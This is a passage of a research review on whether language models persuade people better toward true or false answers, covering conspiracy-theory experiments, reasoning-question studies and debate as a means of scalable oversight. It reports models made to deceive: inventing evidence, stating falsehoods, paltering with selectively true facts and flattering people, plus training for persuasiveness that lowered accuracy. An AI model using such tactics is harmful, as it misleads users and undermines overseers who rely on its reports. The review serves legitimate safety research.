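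A model's concession usually protected the participant from being persuaded. In disagreement trials, the models persuaded 71 percent of people when they did not concede and 8 percent when they did. But the models conceded because they failed to follow instructions, and the protection disappeared with a model that followed them more reliably.

### What the models said

Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each conversation. It found false statements in 94 percent of the conversations in which a model argued for a wrong answer and in 7 percent of those in which a model argued for a right one.

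The 94 percent figure is partly due to the task. It is hard to argue for the wrong answer to a logic or physics question without faulty reasoning, a faulty calculation or an invented fact, and the label covered all three. Models arguing for wrong answers also used less mathematics, appealed less often to scientific principles, and were more likely to begin by acknowledging the other person's point of view.

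GPT-5 made false statements in 4.8 percent of the conversations in which it argued for the right answer, mostly by getting a detail wrong. Almost half of these cases were about whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The model repeatedly gave the height of the shrunken Mount Everest as about 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04. Human persuaders made false statements in 35 percent of their conversations when arguing for the right answer, including the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

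In the conspiracy experiments, the two sides differed less in accuracy. Costello and colleagues scored the factual claims in each conversation from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The table shows the averages.

| Version of GPT-4o | Debunking | Bunking |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | 79 | 70 |
| Study 2: standard | 89 | 77 |
| Study 3: standard, told to be accurate | 91 | 90 |

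The 94 percent figure is the share of conversations with at least one false statement, while the conspiracy scores are averages over many claims. A conversation with dozens of claims can have a high average and still include several made-up ones, so these averages do not show that the models were more honest about conspiracy theories than about reasoning questions. In Study 1, 19.7 percent of bunking claims scored below 40, compared with 10.0 percent of debunking claims.

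### How reliable the accuracy scores are

GPT-4 divided the persuader's replies in the three studies into 95,705 separate factual claims, too many for a person to check easily. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that can search the web, then looked for evidence about each claim and gave the claim a score.

Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method agreed well with human fact-checkers. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method with an OpenAI model. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

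A high correlation shows that the model and the fact-checkers tend to give high and low scores to the same claims, but the model's scores could still all be too high or too low. Adding ten points to every score, for example, would not change the correlation. The 12-point gap between debunking and bunking in Study 2 is therefore more trustworthy than either average on its own.

Even the gap could be misleading if the scoring model treated the two sides differently. Many web pages refute well-known conspiracy theories, so the scoring model might give a lower score to an obscure claim that supports a theory than to an equally obscure claim against it. Human fact-checkers could test this by scoring a random sample of claims from each side without knowing which side each claim came from.

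The labels for reasoning questions have a different weakness. Two researchers checked 140 conversations and agreed well about which contained false statements (kappa = 0.76), but much less about misleading statements (kappa = 0.36). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning complete agreement. All 140 conversations came from Experiment 3, which used GPT-4.5, so the researchers did not directly check the labels for GPT-5 or human persuaders.

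### Flattery went with success

Jones and colleagues also used the labels to look for features of successful conversations. In disagreement trials, a model's odds of success were about 1.5 times as high when it flattered the participant. The estimate adjusts for the participant's initial confidence and whether the assigned answer was right.

Flattery may have helped to persuade people, but it could also have been a response to success, because a model is more likely to praise someone's reasoning after they have accepted its answer. The researchers therefore looked only at the model's first message and adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. Flattery in the model's first message was still associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success.

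This makes the reverse explanation less likely but does not rule out other differences between conversations. People who were easier to persuade could have written opening messages that prompted more flattery, in ways the labels did not capture. Ruling this out would require an experiment that randomly assigns the model to flatter some people and not others.

Flattery can't be essential to persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8 percent, yet GPT-5 was very persuasive.

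### Telling the model to use only accurate arguments

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues tested whether a simple instruction could make a model less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The study had 818 participants and used the standard version of GPT-4o. As before, the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. This time, in both conditions, they told it not to lie or invent evidence, and to use accurate and truthful arguments even if the theory was false.

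Debunking remained about as effective as before, but bunking lost more than half its effect. These figures come from the January version of the paper.

| | Study 2: free to invent evidence | Study 3: told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief from debunking | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| Rise in belief from bunking | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| Truth advantage | 1.0 | 6.4 |

The truth advantage in Study 3 was statistically significant (*p* < .001). Like the earlier studies, Study 3 had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so a general fall in belief could account for some of the advantage. Such a fall counts twice in the comparison, but it would still have to be 3.2 points to explain the whole advantage.

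The instruction also raised the average accuracy score for bunking from 77 in Study 2 to 90, almost the same as the 91 for debunking. GPT-4o could avoid many of the false claims it made in Study 2, so those claims were not simply due to a lack of knowledge.

### Two reasons bunking became weaker

One reason is that GPT-4o argued for the theory as instructed in 85 percent of bunking conversations, but argued against it as instructed in 99 percent of debunking conversations. In the 60 non-compliant bunking conversations that the researchers read, the model often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in the non-compliant bunking conversations, so they in effect debunked the theory.

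The other reason is that bunking was less persuasive even when the model did comply. Costello and colleagues report that its effect in these conversations was 67 percent smaller than in Study 2 and 58 percent smaller than in Study 1. Their other figures suggest that these percentages are what remained of the effect, rather than how much it shrank. If *x* is the average rise in belief when the model complied, the overall average should be:

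0.854*x* + 0.146 × (−14.4) = 4.8

This gives an *x* of about 8.1 points, or 68 percent of the effect in Study 2 and 59 percent of that in Study 1. The reduction from Study 2 was therefore probably about a third.

The two reasons contributed about equally to the 7.1-point fall in bunking's effect between Studies 2 and 3. Weaker persuasion in compliant conversations, where the effect fell from 11.9 to 8.1 points, accounts for about 3.8 points, and the conversations in which the model failed to comply account for the other 3.3. This division is rough because the researchers recruited participants for the two studies separately.

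Comparing all debunking conversations with only the bunking conversations in which the model complied would be unfair. The model probably declined to argue for the theories that were hardest to support with accurate evidence, which would leave the bunking side with easier theories. The researchers therefore also had the model write an opening reply for the opposite side of each conversation, and kept only the conversations in which it argued both sides.

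In this matched comparison, bunking still moved belief 3.2 points less than debunking (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1, *p* = .038). The researchers looked for the causes only after seeing the main result. The evidence is therefore strong that the accuracy instruction gave truth an advantage, but weaker that truth keeps this advantage when the model is willing to argue for either side.

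The results also suggest that false claims helped the model more when it promoted the theories than when it debunked them. The accuracy of debunking rose from 79 in Study 1 to 91 in Study 3, but debunking changed belief by about the same amount. The model seems to have had enough accurate evidence against most of the theories that inventing more added little. Accurate evidence for them was scarcer, so the model lost more persuasive power when it had to stop inventing claims.

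Invented evidence helps explain why Studies 1 and 2 found no clear truth advantage. It could make up for the shortage of real evidence for a false theory, as long as participants did not recognise it as invented.

The accuracy instruction is a limited safeguard because it works only if someone includes it. A person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave it out or give the model permission to lie, as the researchers did in the other studies. Costello and colleagues therefore describe it as a proof of concept, not as protection against a determined user.

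### Misleading people with true statements

Even when GPT-4o followed the accuracy instruction, it increased people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues think it did so by paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are individually true.

Suppose a model tries to persuade someone that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals to control the weather. It could point out that the American military seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and that some aircraft trails last for hours. It could leave out that cloud seeding is a different technique, that a proposal is not a secret programme, and that ordinary trails of ice crystals can last for hours in cold, humid air. The listener might then conclude that the spraying is real, although the model has stated nothing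 false.

A fact-checker who examined these statements one by one would give them all high scores. The scoring method in the conspiracy studies has this weakness, because Sonar Pro received each claim separately. An average score of 90 shows that most of the claims were accurate, but it is weak evidence that the conversation as a whole gave an accurate picture. To catch paltering, a checker would have to consider what the statements together lead someone to believe, and what missing information would change that belief.

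The two researchers who labelled the reasoning conversations agreed less about misleading statements than about anything else they labelled. Jones and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of judging such statements consistently could also make it hard to monitor models for misleading behaviour.

The evidence that paltering caused the remaining rise in belief is indirect. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3, so a large effect did not require false claims. But the researchers did not randomly assign conversations to be accurate, and the most accurate ones may have been about theories with more truth in them. A direct test would give everyone the same true statements but only some people the missing context.

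Models rarely relied on paltering alone in the reasoning experiments. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4 percent, contained misleading statements but no false ones. This is unsurprising, since the models were allowed to lie and had to defend demonstrably wrong answers. The result does not show how often a model would palter if it had to avoid false statements, or if the subject offered many facts that seemed to support the false side.

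A comparison of two models also suggests that a model can show fewer visible signs of weakness without being more honest. When arguing for wrong answers on the same questions, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84 percent of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 66 percent. Both models made false statements in nearly all conversations. The comparison is tentative because the label for misleading statements was the least reliable.

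### More persuasive methods were less accurate

A model can become less accurate even when nobody asks it to argue for a falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this in their 2025 study, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers tried different instructions and training methods to see which made the models more persuasive, and used a model to check 466,769 of the claims the models made.

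The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as possible. But the more persuasive models became less accurate when they followed it. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 percent with the others.

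Training had similar effects. In one method, a second model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A change OpenAI made to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 had larger effects. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

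These results could mean that false claims are more persuasive, or that models make more mistakes when they try to give more information. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. The methods that increased persuasion usually also increased the number of factual claims, and once the researchers took that number into account, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion. Telling one model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive either.

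However, that last test could show little about the effect of false claims, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Study 3 on conspiracy theories seems to conflict with this result, since bunking became weaker when the model had to avoid false claims. This may be because the topics differ. Both sides of a political issue usually have many accurate facts to draw on, so invented claims may add little. A false conspiracy theory has fewer, so invented claims can add more. In both studies, a model could apparently be persuasive without false claims when it had enough accurate material.

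The political study shows that a company could make a model less accurate just by training it to be more persuasive. The study did not measure a truth advantage, because policy positions are not correct or incorrect in the way that quiz answers are.

### Which models the experiments tested

The experiments that compared arguments for true and false conclusions used models from several generations.

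| Subject of the experiment | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | GPT-3 | 2020 |
| Google's Web of Lies test | Gemma 2 27B and three Gemini models | 2024 or earlier |
| Quiz questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 | 2024 |
| Conspiracy theories, Studies 1 to 3 | GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Reasoning questions | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 2025 |
| Conspiracy theories, Study 4 | Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 2025, except Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |

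Claude Opus 4.6 is the only 2026 model in the table. The models in Study 4 differed in which side they argued more persuasively, so there is little reason to expect that newer models will all behave alike or that truth will gain an advantage as models improve.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the retitled version of the expert-persuader study mentioned earlier, included Claude Opus 4.6 and the more recent GPT-5.4. But it measured donations to charity and agreement with British policy positions, neither of which has a correct answer, so it can't show whether the models were better at arguing for true conclusions.

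The results support the idea that the amount of information matters. In the first experiment, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. A model can produce information quickly for either side, although the false side may require it to invent more.

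The researchers tested the accuracy instruction in Study 3 only on GPT-4o, so there is less evidence about its effect than about the difference between true and false conclusions. A newer model told to be accurate might abandon false theories more often, which would increase the truth advantage. It might instead argue its assigned side more consistently and choose misleading facts more skilfully, which would reduce the advantage. We can't tell from the GPT-4o results which is more likely.

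## Putting an honest and a dishonest model before the same judge

In the experiments with language models described so far, participants heard from one persuader at a time. If the model invented a source or left out a fact that hurt its case, only the participant could catch it, and participants often knew too little to do so. One possible remedy is to add a second model that argues for the opposite answer and has an incentive to point out the first model's mistakes.

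Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Irving and his colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the consultancy judge's position to that of anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

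Consultancy tests both truthful and deceptive persuasion, so its results can be converted into a truth advantage. As in the reasoning experiments, if half the advisers argue for the right answer, the truth advantage is twice the amount by which the advisers as a group raise accuracy above the unaided level.

### One question in both formats

Many of these experiments use reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge has not read. In an invented example, the question is why a pilot turns back before reaching a colony. The correct answer is that she has learned it is deserted, and the wrong answer is that she is short of fuel. The judge sees the question, both answers and whatever the advisers write. Advisers can quote the story, and the software marks quotations that match it word for word.

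In consultancy, a dishonest consultant might quote a real sentence from the story about the fuel gauge dropping below a quarter. If the judge asks about the colony, the consultant can reply that it is only the pilot's destination and quote a harmless description. Nothing the judge has seen contradicts the fuel explanation, so the judge would have to suspect that another passage exists and press the consultant for it.

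In a debate, the judge sees the same fuel quotation beside a rival argument. The dishonest debater is paltering, which means using an accurate quotation to mislead. The honest debater can supply the missing context by quoting the message that the colonists have left and a sentence showing that a quarter of a tank is enough for the round trip. This works only if the honest debater finds the right passages and the judge sees why they matter.

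### From no benefit to a clear one

In the first tests with human judges, reading arguments for both sides did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments. Later that year, the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

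Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a different result with longer exchanges. Judges could comment after each round and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04).

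Both figures are well above chance. In nine out of ten debates, the judge's initial estimate was between 45 and 55 percent, so unaided accuracy would have been about 50 percent. Even in consultancy, where nobody challenged the adviser, accuracy was 24 points higher than that, and doubling this gain gives truth an advantage of about 48 points.

Michael and colleagues also report that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, so judges were right more often than chance even when the consultant was lying. If half the consultants were honest, the 74 percent average implies that judges were right about 88 percent of the time with an honest one.

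The judges had several protections that participants in the quiz and conspiracy experiments lacked. They knew the consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer, they could ask for verified quotations, and they could continue the conversation as long as they thought it worthwhile. Many had also debated competitively.

Even so, judges in consultancies were too confident when they were wrong. The researchers scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50 percent at the start and stops scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 points of the consultancy score. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer three times out of four, but on average they would have scored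 higher by saying 50 percent at the start and stopping.

### When the dishonest adviser was a poor liar

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as an adviser. Judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates between two copies of GPT-4 and 80 percent in consultancies with one copy, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference.

Judges were right 74 percent of the time when GPT-4 was honest and 87 percent of the time when it was dishonest. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges strong evidence that its answer was wrong, whereas honest arguments could never fully remove their doubts.

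Google's Web of Lies test also found that models were much worse at defending wrong answers. Later models showed no consistent weakness at this, so these consultancy results probably understate how often a current model could deceive a judge. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, supplying less than half as much new quoted material per round as the human debaters and often repeating quotations.

### Does making debaters more persuasive help the truth?

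In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. They improved its arguments by generating 16 candidates for each and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges, who had completed a training phase, were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no adviser. Model judges were right 76, 54 and 48 percent of the time in the same three conditions.

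Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. This is surprising, because questions let a judge direct the debate toward whatever they are unsure about. The opposing debater may already have been raising the objections that mattered. The result suggests that judges benefit more from what the debaters say than from taking part themselves.

Khan and colleagues then tested whether greater persuasiveness helps the honest side more than the dishonest one:

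1. They created 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. Some debaters chose the most persuasive of several arguments, and some revised their arguments after criticism. The model that selected the arguments did not see the story.
2. The debaters argued against each other, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.
3. The researchers gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. They also calculated separate ratings for arguing right and wrong answers.
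4. On a new set of questions, they had copies of the same debater argue against each other, and measured how often the judge was right.

Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were also more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, selecting more persuasive arguments helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and the judge became less accurate.

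The difference probably arises because a consultant can use any argument that persuades the judge, while a debater's arguments must also withstand the opponent's reply. Khan and colleagues add that the models were already good at defending right answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones. The consultancy result is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that methods for making a single model more persuasive often made it less accurate.

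These judges were all language models, however. The nearest evidence with human judges comes from comparing GPT-4 with the skilled human advisers used by Michael and colleagues. Judges were more accurate with the human advisers in debate (84 percent against 78) and less accurate in consultancy (74 percent against 80). That is the same pattern, but both differences could be due to chance.

### How much comes from the quotations

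Verified quotations favour the honest side, because a story usually contains more passages that support the right answer. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Judges who saw only the quotations were more accurate than when they saw both quotations and arguments, so the advisers' arguments helped the dishonest side.

Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different version of the story. The judge would have two confident accounts and no way to check either. Quotations can't explain all of debate's lead over consultancy, though, because advisers could use them in both formats.

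Some of that lead comes from the judge seeing a case for each answer, rather than from the rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) included a format called double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments for both answers and the advisers don't respond to each other. The table shows how often the judge, a language model, was right.

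| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, no replies | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all of the nine-point improvement over a single consultant came from hearing the other side's case. On hard questions, replies accounted for about two-fifths of the improvement. Replies may matter more on hard questions because the decisive evidence is less obvious, though these differences are small.

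In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that consultancy is a weak comparison for debate because half the consultants are trying to mislead the judge. A judge who ignored every consultant would avoid that harm, so debate is informative only if it also improves on the judge's unaided answers. In their experiments, which used model judges on a range of tasks, debate did better than consultancy. Debate also did better than having the judge answer alone when the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

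### Debates about factual claims

Judges of the story questions knew almost nothing about the subject and could rely on genuine quotations, whereas people who consult a chatbot often have some prior belief and no guarantee that its evidence is real. Two later studies came closer to that situation.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19. Some judges held mainstream beliefs and others sceptical ones. The advisers could refer to evidence, but the judges could not see the underlying articles. Debate did better than consultancy here too. A further test on climate claims used only model judges.

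Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges had no hidden text or verified quotations to rely on. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely gave up research into them. One debater described the airliner Concorde and the ban that kept it off American routes, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

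Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among the 92 people who read a debate (*p* = .028). Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51 to 49 percent. The truth advantage in consultancy was therefore about −5 points, which is too close to zero in so small a group to show that honest and dishonest consultants differed in persuasiveness. Carro and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the two kinds of consultant.

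The improvement from debate is weak evidence that debate helped, because that group started below chance. If the debate had only confused people and made them guess again, their accuracy would still have risen toward 50 percent, and 58 percent is not clearly above 50 in a group of 92. Better evidence comes from two other groups, who also read a debate and gave an answer before discussing it with other people or with AI models.

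Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48 to 59 percent. Of these, 58 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way, a split that would be very unlikely if the debates had favoured neither side. The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker. The two changes in accuracy differ by about 13 points, but the margin of error is about 15, mostly because so few people took part in consultancy.

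Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 percent with a consultant, and from 58 to 68 percent among the 92 people who only read a debate. Claude and GPT-4.5 had similar effects in the quiz and reasoning experiments.

Debate was less reliable with model judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in the training data of many of the model judges, so debate gave them less new information but could still mislead them.

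### Detective stories and a null result

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found no such benefit. Each of their 369 participants read a debate between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story, without seeing the story. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. About 52 percent of participants chose the culprit, little better than chance.

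In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical manipulation, which moved verdicts toward that side whether it was right or wrong. The manipulations do not explain the null result, because only about 51 percent of the 72 people who read a debate without one reached the right verdict.

Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The researchers interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the experiment used only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in the same two. Those two stories may have been easier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

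The rules gave the honest side little chance to expose a misleading argument. Both models had to stick to facts from the story, so the dishonest one could mislead only by choosing and interpreting true facts. The usual reply is to cite the omitted fact, but the researchers planned the evidence in advance and did not allow new evidence in the rebuttals. In the pilot example, this rule would stop the honest debater from answering the fuel quotation with the sentence about the return journey. The researchers had also chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty.

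### Does opposition restore a truth advantage?

The table compares the experiments that report accuracy for human judges. For Carro and colleagues, the debate figure combines the three groups. The last column is twice the change in accuracy from consultancy.

| Experiment | Verified quotations | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate | Truth advantage in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Yes | about 50% | 74% | 84% | +48 |
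| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Yes | about 50% | 80% | 78% | +60 |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | 60% | 78% | 88% | +36 |
| Carro and colleagues | No | 48–51% | 49% | 59% | −5 |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | No | not measured | not tested | 52% | not tested |

When judges could rely on verified quotations, a single adviser was much more persuasive arguing for true answers than for false ones, and adding a competent opponent raised the judges' accuracy by about ten points. When judges could not rely on such quotations, a single adviser was about equally persuasive either way. Adding an opponent then gave true answers a modest advantage in one experiment and none in the other.

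This pattern suggests that judges benefit more from evidence they can check than from hearing an opposing debater. But the experiments with quotations also used trained or experienced judges and older models, and nobody has tested human judges on the same questions with and without quotations. The direct evidence that quotations matter comes from Khan and colleagues' tests with model judges.

Opposition seems to help most when the honest side can produce evidence that its opponent left out and the judge can recognise that evidence as genuine. All these experiments used questions with known answers, and most used subjects on which the judges had no strong opinion. Only Rahman and colleagues tested people on a subject of intense public dispute, and even there scientific sources could settle the claims.

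## What the results mean for AI-assisted reflection

When someone disagrees with an AI assistant, discusses the question with it and adopts its answer, the chance that the new answer is right depends on how often the assistant is right and on whether people are more readily persuaded when it is right than when it is wrong. The experiments measured only the second factor.

### How much a changed mind is worth

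Suppose an AI assistant is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with people over questions with two possible answers. If people switch to its answer 80 percent of the time when it is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong, they switch to a right answer 56 times and a wrong answer 12 times. About 82 percent of those 68 switches are therefore to the right answer. The assistant was right in only 70 percent of the disagreements, so a person's agreement adds some evidence that its answer is correct.

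In general, let *q* be the chance that the assistant is right when the two disagree, *a* the chance that the person comes round when it is right, and *b* the chance that the person comes round when it is wrong. The chance that a changed mind is correct is:

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

The numerator counts people who move to a right answer, and the denominator counts everyone who moves. If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and leave *q*. In the example, if people changed their minds 80 percent of the time whether the assistant was right or wrong, 56 would move to a right answer and 24 to a wrong one, so 70 percent of the changed minds would be right. A person's agreement would then give no further evidence that the assistant was right.

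If an assistant changes people's minds with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong, a change of mind multiplies the odds that the assistant is right by *a*/*b*. The strength of the evidence depends on this ratio, whereas the truth advantage is the difference, *a* − *b*. An assistant that is very persuasive even when it is wrong can't have a high ratio, because *a* can't exceed 1. If it succeeds 95 percent of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is at most about 1.05.

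The table applies the formula to the persuasion rates that Jones and colleagues estimated for people with different levels of initial confidence. The last three columns are calculated from those estimates; the researchers did not report them.

| Initial confidence | *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* | Changed minds that are right if *q* = 50% | Changed minds that are right if *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
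| 50% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 56% | 92% |

Persuading someone who is unsure is almost no evidence that the persuader was right, and persuading someone who is confident is only weak evidence. The human persuaders in Experiment 4 succeeded less often than GPT-5, but their successes were stronger evidence that they were right. They persuaded 65 percent of people when they were right and 33 percent when they were wrong, a ratio of about 2. With *q* at 50 percent, 66 percent of the people they persuaded would end up with the right answer, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5.

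Keeping an answer is also evidence about whether it was right. Among people who were 90 percent confident, an estimated 40 percent of those who were right kept their answer, compared with 23 percent of those who were wrong. The ratio of these rates is 1.7, higher than the 1.28 for changing an answer. If the assistant is right in half of the disagreements, an answer that a person keeps after the conversation is right about 63 percent of the time. If the assistant is right in 90 percent of them, such an answer is right only 16 percent of the time, because the person was probably wrong to begin with.

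### What the formula assumes

Because *q* covers only disagreements, it can be much lower than the assistant's overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant gets 90 percent of questions right, a person gets 80 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. The assistant alone is right on 18 percent of questions and the person alone on 8 percent, so the assistant is right in 69 percent of their disagreements. People who know more about a subject have less reason to assume that a disagreement is their own mistake.

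The formula also treats *a* and *b* as the same for every question. Real assistants probably make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where people are least able to notice them. If so, *b* would be higher for real mistakes than in an experiment where researchers choose which wrong answers the model defends. The estimates for *a* and *b* come from an exploratory analysis of two models and 30 questions, so small differences between the percentages in the table mean little.

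The conspiracy experiments can't provide values for *a* and *b*. In Study 1, belief rose by about 14 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by about 12 points when it argued against one. These are average changes on a 100-point scale, not shares of people who changed their minds. Many participants also had no definite answer to give up, because they started out undecided.

If we counted the people whose belief shifted by at least some chosen amount, the ratio of debunking to bunking would depend on that amount. It would be about 2 for shifts of at least 40 points but below 1 for shifts of at least 10 or 20 points, which Costello and colleagues found were more common with bunking.

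### Revising a judgment or a preference

Suppose Maya plans to keep caring for her elderly father at home, but after half an hour with an AI assistant, she decides that he should move into a care home. Part of her decision rests on facts, such as the cost and his risk of falling. If she couldn't have recognised a false claim about these, her agreement gives no reason to believe the claims beyond the assistant's own reliability. The rest of her decision depends on how much weight his wish to stay at home deserves against her own work and health. The experiments provide no values of *a* and *b* for that part, and it is less clear what a right answer would be.

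Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, and Amanda Askell suggested one meaning of a "right" preference in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Ideally, this is the answer someone would give if they could avoid their biases, had all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Maya's new preference would be right in this sense if she would still hold it under those conditions. Irving and Askell caution that it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for real people.

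Reflection could help with one approach to training AI systems, in which developers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of people's values on the answers, and then optimise an AI system to score well according to that model. Irving and Askell suggest that people may give better answers when asked which option they prefer in light of an argument than when asked directly.

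But they didn't assume that people would judge the arguments well. They describe debate as an amplifier, which could correct the biases of a strong judge but worsen those of a weak one. They suspected that debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and wanted experiments to find out whether people are above it. Later experiments suggest that unsure people are poor judges of a single adviser. That is an inference from the results, and the essay proposes giving the judge two opposing advisers.

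The formula shows what could go wrong if a developer collected people's judgments after they had talked with its model. Suppose the model and its raters disagree on 1,000 questions, the model is right on 700, and the raters switch to its answer 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

| Source of the answer | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Raters before the conversation | 300 |
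| Raters after the conversation | 620 |
| The model alone | 700 |

The conversation more than doubles the raters' accuracy, but the developer would get more accurate answers by copying the model's. The raters also endorse 240 of the model's 300 mistakes. A developer who treated their endorsement as independent confirmation would train the next model to repeat those mistakes, which would then appear to have more human support.

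The problem could grow if the developer rewarded the model for persuading raters. Such training would tend to raise both *a* and *b*, and as both approach 1, so does their ratio. Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiments suggest that *b* could rise faster, since selecting more persuasive arguments helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. The effect would be especially hard to detect on questions of value, because raters can report whether an argument convinced them, but there is no answer key to check whether it should have.

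### Ordinary assistants have no instructions to deceive

The experiments forced models to defend wrong answers, which ordinary assistants aren't instructed to do. Costello and colleagues express the chance of successful deception as the chance that an AI system acts deceptively, multiplied by the chance that it persuades someone when it does. Their experiments made the first chance very high to measure the second. Similarly, the experiments with assigned answers estimate *b* but not *q* for an ordinary assistant.

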